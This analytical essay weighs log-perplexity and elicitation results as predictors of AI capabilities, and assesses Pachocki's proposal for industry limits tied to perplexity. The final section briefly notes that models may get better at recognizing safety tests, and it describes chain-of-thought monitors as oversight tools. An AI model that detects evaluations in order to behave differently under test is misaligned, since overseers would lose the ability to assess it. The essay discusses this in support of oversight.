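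Snell's results fit this account. On all four benchmarks, an ability that a small model showed only after fine-tuning later appeared in larger models given just a few examples in the prompt. Similarly, users once had to ask for step-by-step reasoning, which later became standard, though partly through deliberate training. Pachocki writes that GPT-4's skill at chain-of-thought reasoning led OpenAI to develop it further and build reasoning models. A tester would make the same forecast whether scale or training made an ability standard, but a developer hoping to avoid a dangerous ability needs to know which was responsible.

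The ARC-AGI-3 results give Clark's rule mixed support. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra did better in the Standard harness than GPT-5.6 Sol had done in an improved one, though the two were tested on different sets of games. At low effort, Astra did worse than Sol had, so the newer model made the better harness unnecessary only in some settings.

The rule should fail for some abilities. If a question can only be answered from a company's private database, a larger model will still need that database. Post-training can also hide an ability instead of making it standard. GPT-4's base model could apparently identify writers from their style, but the chat version often declined to guess.

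Clark told this story after Mythos existed, and it was about a prediction that had succeeded. It would be better evidence if Anthropic had published a list of the abilities it expected beforehand. Before training a new model, developers could easily list the tasks that the current one completes only with fine-tuning, hundreds of attempts or a special harness, and later report how many the new model completed with an ordinary prompt. They would also need a comparison list of tasks that the current model failed even with elicitation. If the new model did equally well on both lists, the elicitation results would not have helped predict which tasks it could do.

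Clark also forecast that other companies would have systems like Mythos within a few months, and that open-weight models from China would follow a year to a year and a half later. By November, Pachocki was describing "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity among OpenAI's models, which fits the first prediction. It's too early to judge the second.

### One number for latent ability

Clark's rule covers only abilities that someone has already elicited. Pachocki thinks log-perplexity can also serve as a warning of abilities nobody has named, because new ones have kept appearing as prediction error has fallen. He made his proposal on 22 November 2026, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

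OpenAI published these values with it. The second column converts each one into the average probability that the model gives to the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms and a geometric average:

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | Model | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
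| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Recent models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A model he doesn't name | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Future models | Further abilities, which he can't yet identify |

These small differences accumulate over a long text. A model at 0.76 assigns a 1,000-token passage a probability about 10⁶⁵ times as high as a model at 0.91 does.

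These numbers are based on OpenAI's own computer code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the code as a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of training. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on this measure most, but he concedes that the choice of text matters. Because of the text they were trained on, GPT-2 and GPT-3's skill at predicting code is a poor guide to their general abilities. A model's skill at predicting code may also be a poor guide to other skills, such as giving medical advice.

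The table's serious weakness as a forecast is that OpenAI matched the abilities to the values only after it had built the models. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky says that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which values. Pachocki himself writes that this was not at all clear beforehand. His prediction for 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore only that something important will happen. It could be proved wrong if nothing new appeared, but nobody can tell from it what to test for.

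The same objection appeared before the proposal in a forum discussion, *are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, which includes the complaint that GPT-3's impact "had nothing whatsoever to do with" its perplexity on a standard set of text.

### Why similar scores can hide different abilities

GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar log-perplexities but very different abilities. Pachocki lists this as a limitation, noting that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Log-perplexity therefore fails as a measure of what users will see, but it may still measure latent ability, since two models with the same potential should get the same score even if developers have brought out much more of it in one. OpenAI could test whether GPT-4's base model had GPT-5.2's potential by giving it the newer model's post-training and comparing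 the results.

The similarity may also come partly from a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer, and models from GPT-4o onwards used another with about twice as many possible tokens. Suppose a model's total penalty on a text is 910. If the old tokenizer splits the text into 1,000 tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.91. If the new one splits it into 950, the log-perplexity is 0.96, although the model predicts the text equally well. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph may not correct for this change, in which case it could understate the progress in pretraining after GPT-4. The size of any error depends on how differently the two tokenizers split code.

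This partly explains another difficulty Pachocki acknowledges, which is comparing companies that use different test texts and training data. Microsoft has managed one comparison because it has access to OpenAI's test text and uses the same tokenizer. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He suggests that companies may need to measure error per byte of text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and to agree on other test texts.

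MAI-2 Base could be a useful test of Pachocki's idea. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that in October Microsoft had finished pretraining what appears to be this model but had not finished post-training it. If the finished model is about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the score will have predicted capability across two companies. This would be limited evidence, because Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property and the two models may be similar for other reasons.

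Pachocki also concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. According to the news site PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers similarly object that a model with a low score isn't necessarily accurate. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 60% every time, so it gets all ten right, with an average penalty of 0.51. The second gives the right answer 95% on eight questions and 20% on the other two, so it gets only eight right, but its average penalty is 0.36. The second model has the better log-perplexity because it is much more confident when it is right.

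His remaining concern is that nobody knows how low the score can go. Some of any text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would make errors. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error. An equal fall from 0.70 to 0.62 would remove four-fifths of what was left. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in ability, but forecasters who don't know the floor can't tell how large a leap to prepare for. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares prediction error with human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but doesn't rise or fall in step with it.

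Mowshowitz questions how much the score has to do with OpenAI's mathematical results. Perplexity and mathematical ability both improved over the same period, but so did nearly everything else about the models. Separating the causes would require comparing models that differ in log-perplexity but have the same post-training, tools and computing budget. OpenAI probably has such models, but the published graph doesn't make that comparison.

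### Limits based on perplexity

Pachocki wants companies to use the measure to slow down. They would agree on a first limit, defined by perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Further limits would follow. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He also wants companies to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range before anyone uses such a model.

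He expects existing safety audits to become less reliable in that range, and models to become better at recognizing tests. That strengthens the case for a measure that doesn't depend on how a model answers. Perplexity can also be measured during pretraining, months before a developer could finish a full set of tests. A staff member at METR, speaking personally, considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than computing power, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of it.

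The proposal is far from a working rule. Pachocki set no first value and no date, and he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report relayed by International Business Times. Companies would also need a test text that none of them could train on. OpenAI's code is a poor choice because its rivals can't see it, and if OpenAI shared it, they could train on it. An independent body could keep a text secret and score every company's models, but it would need access to base models, which companies rarely release.

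A limit on perplexity alone would also leave out most of the ways people bring out latent ability. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go far below GPT-4's perplexity, OpenAI could still have built GPT-5.2 by improving its post-training. Pachocki allows for this by mentioning "other measurements", but he doesn't say what they would be. To cover an overhang, these measurements would have to include what a model can do after fine-tuning, with a good harness and with a large token budget. Companies would then need the same elicitation tests that Pachocki hopes perplexity can supplement.
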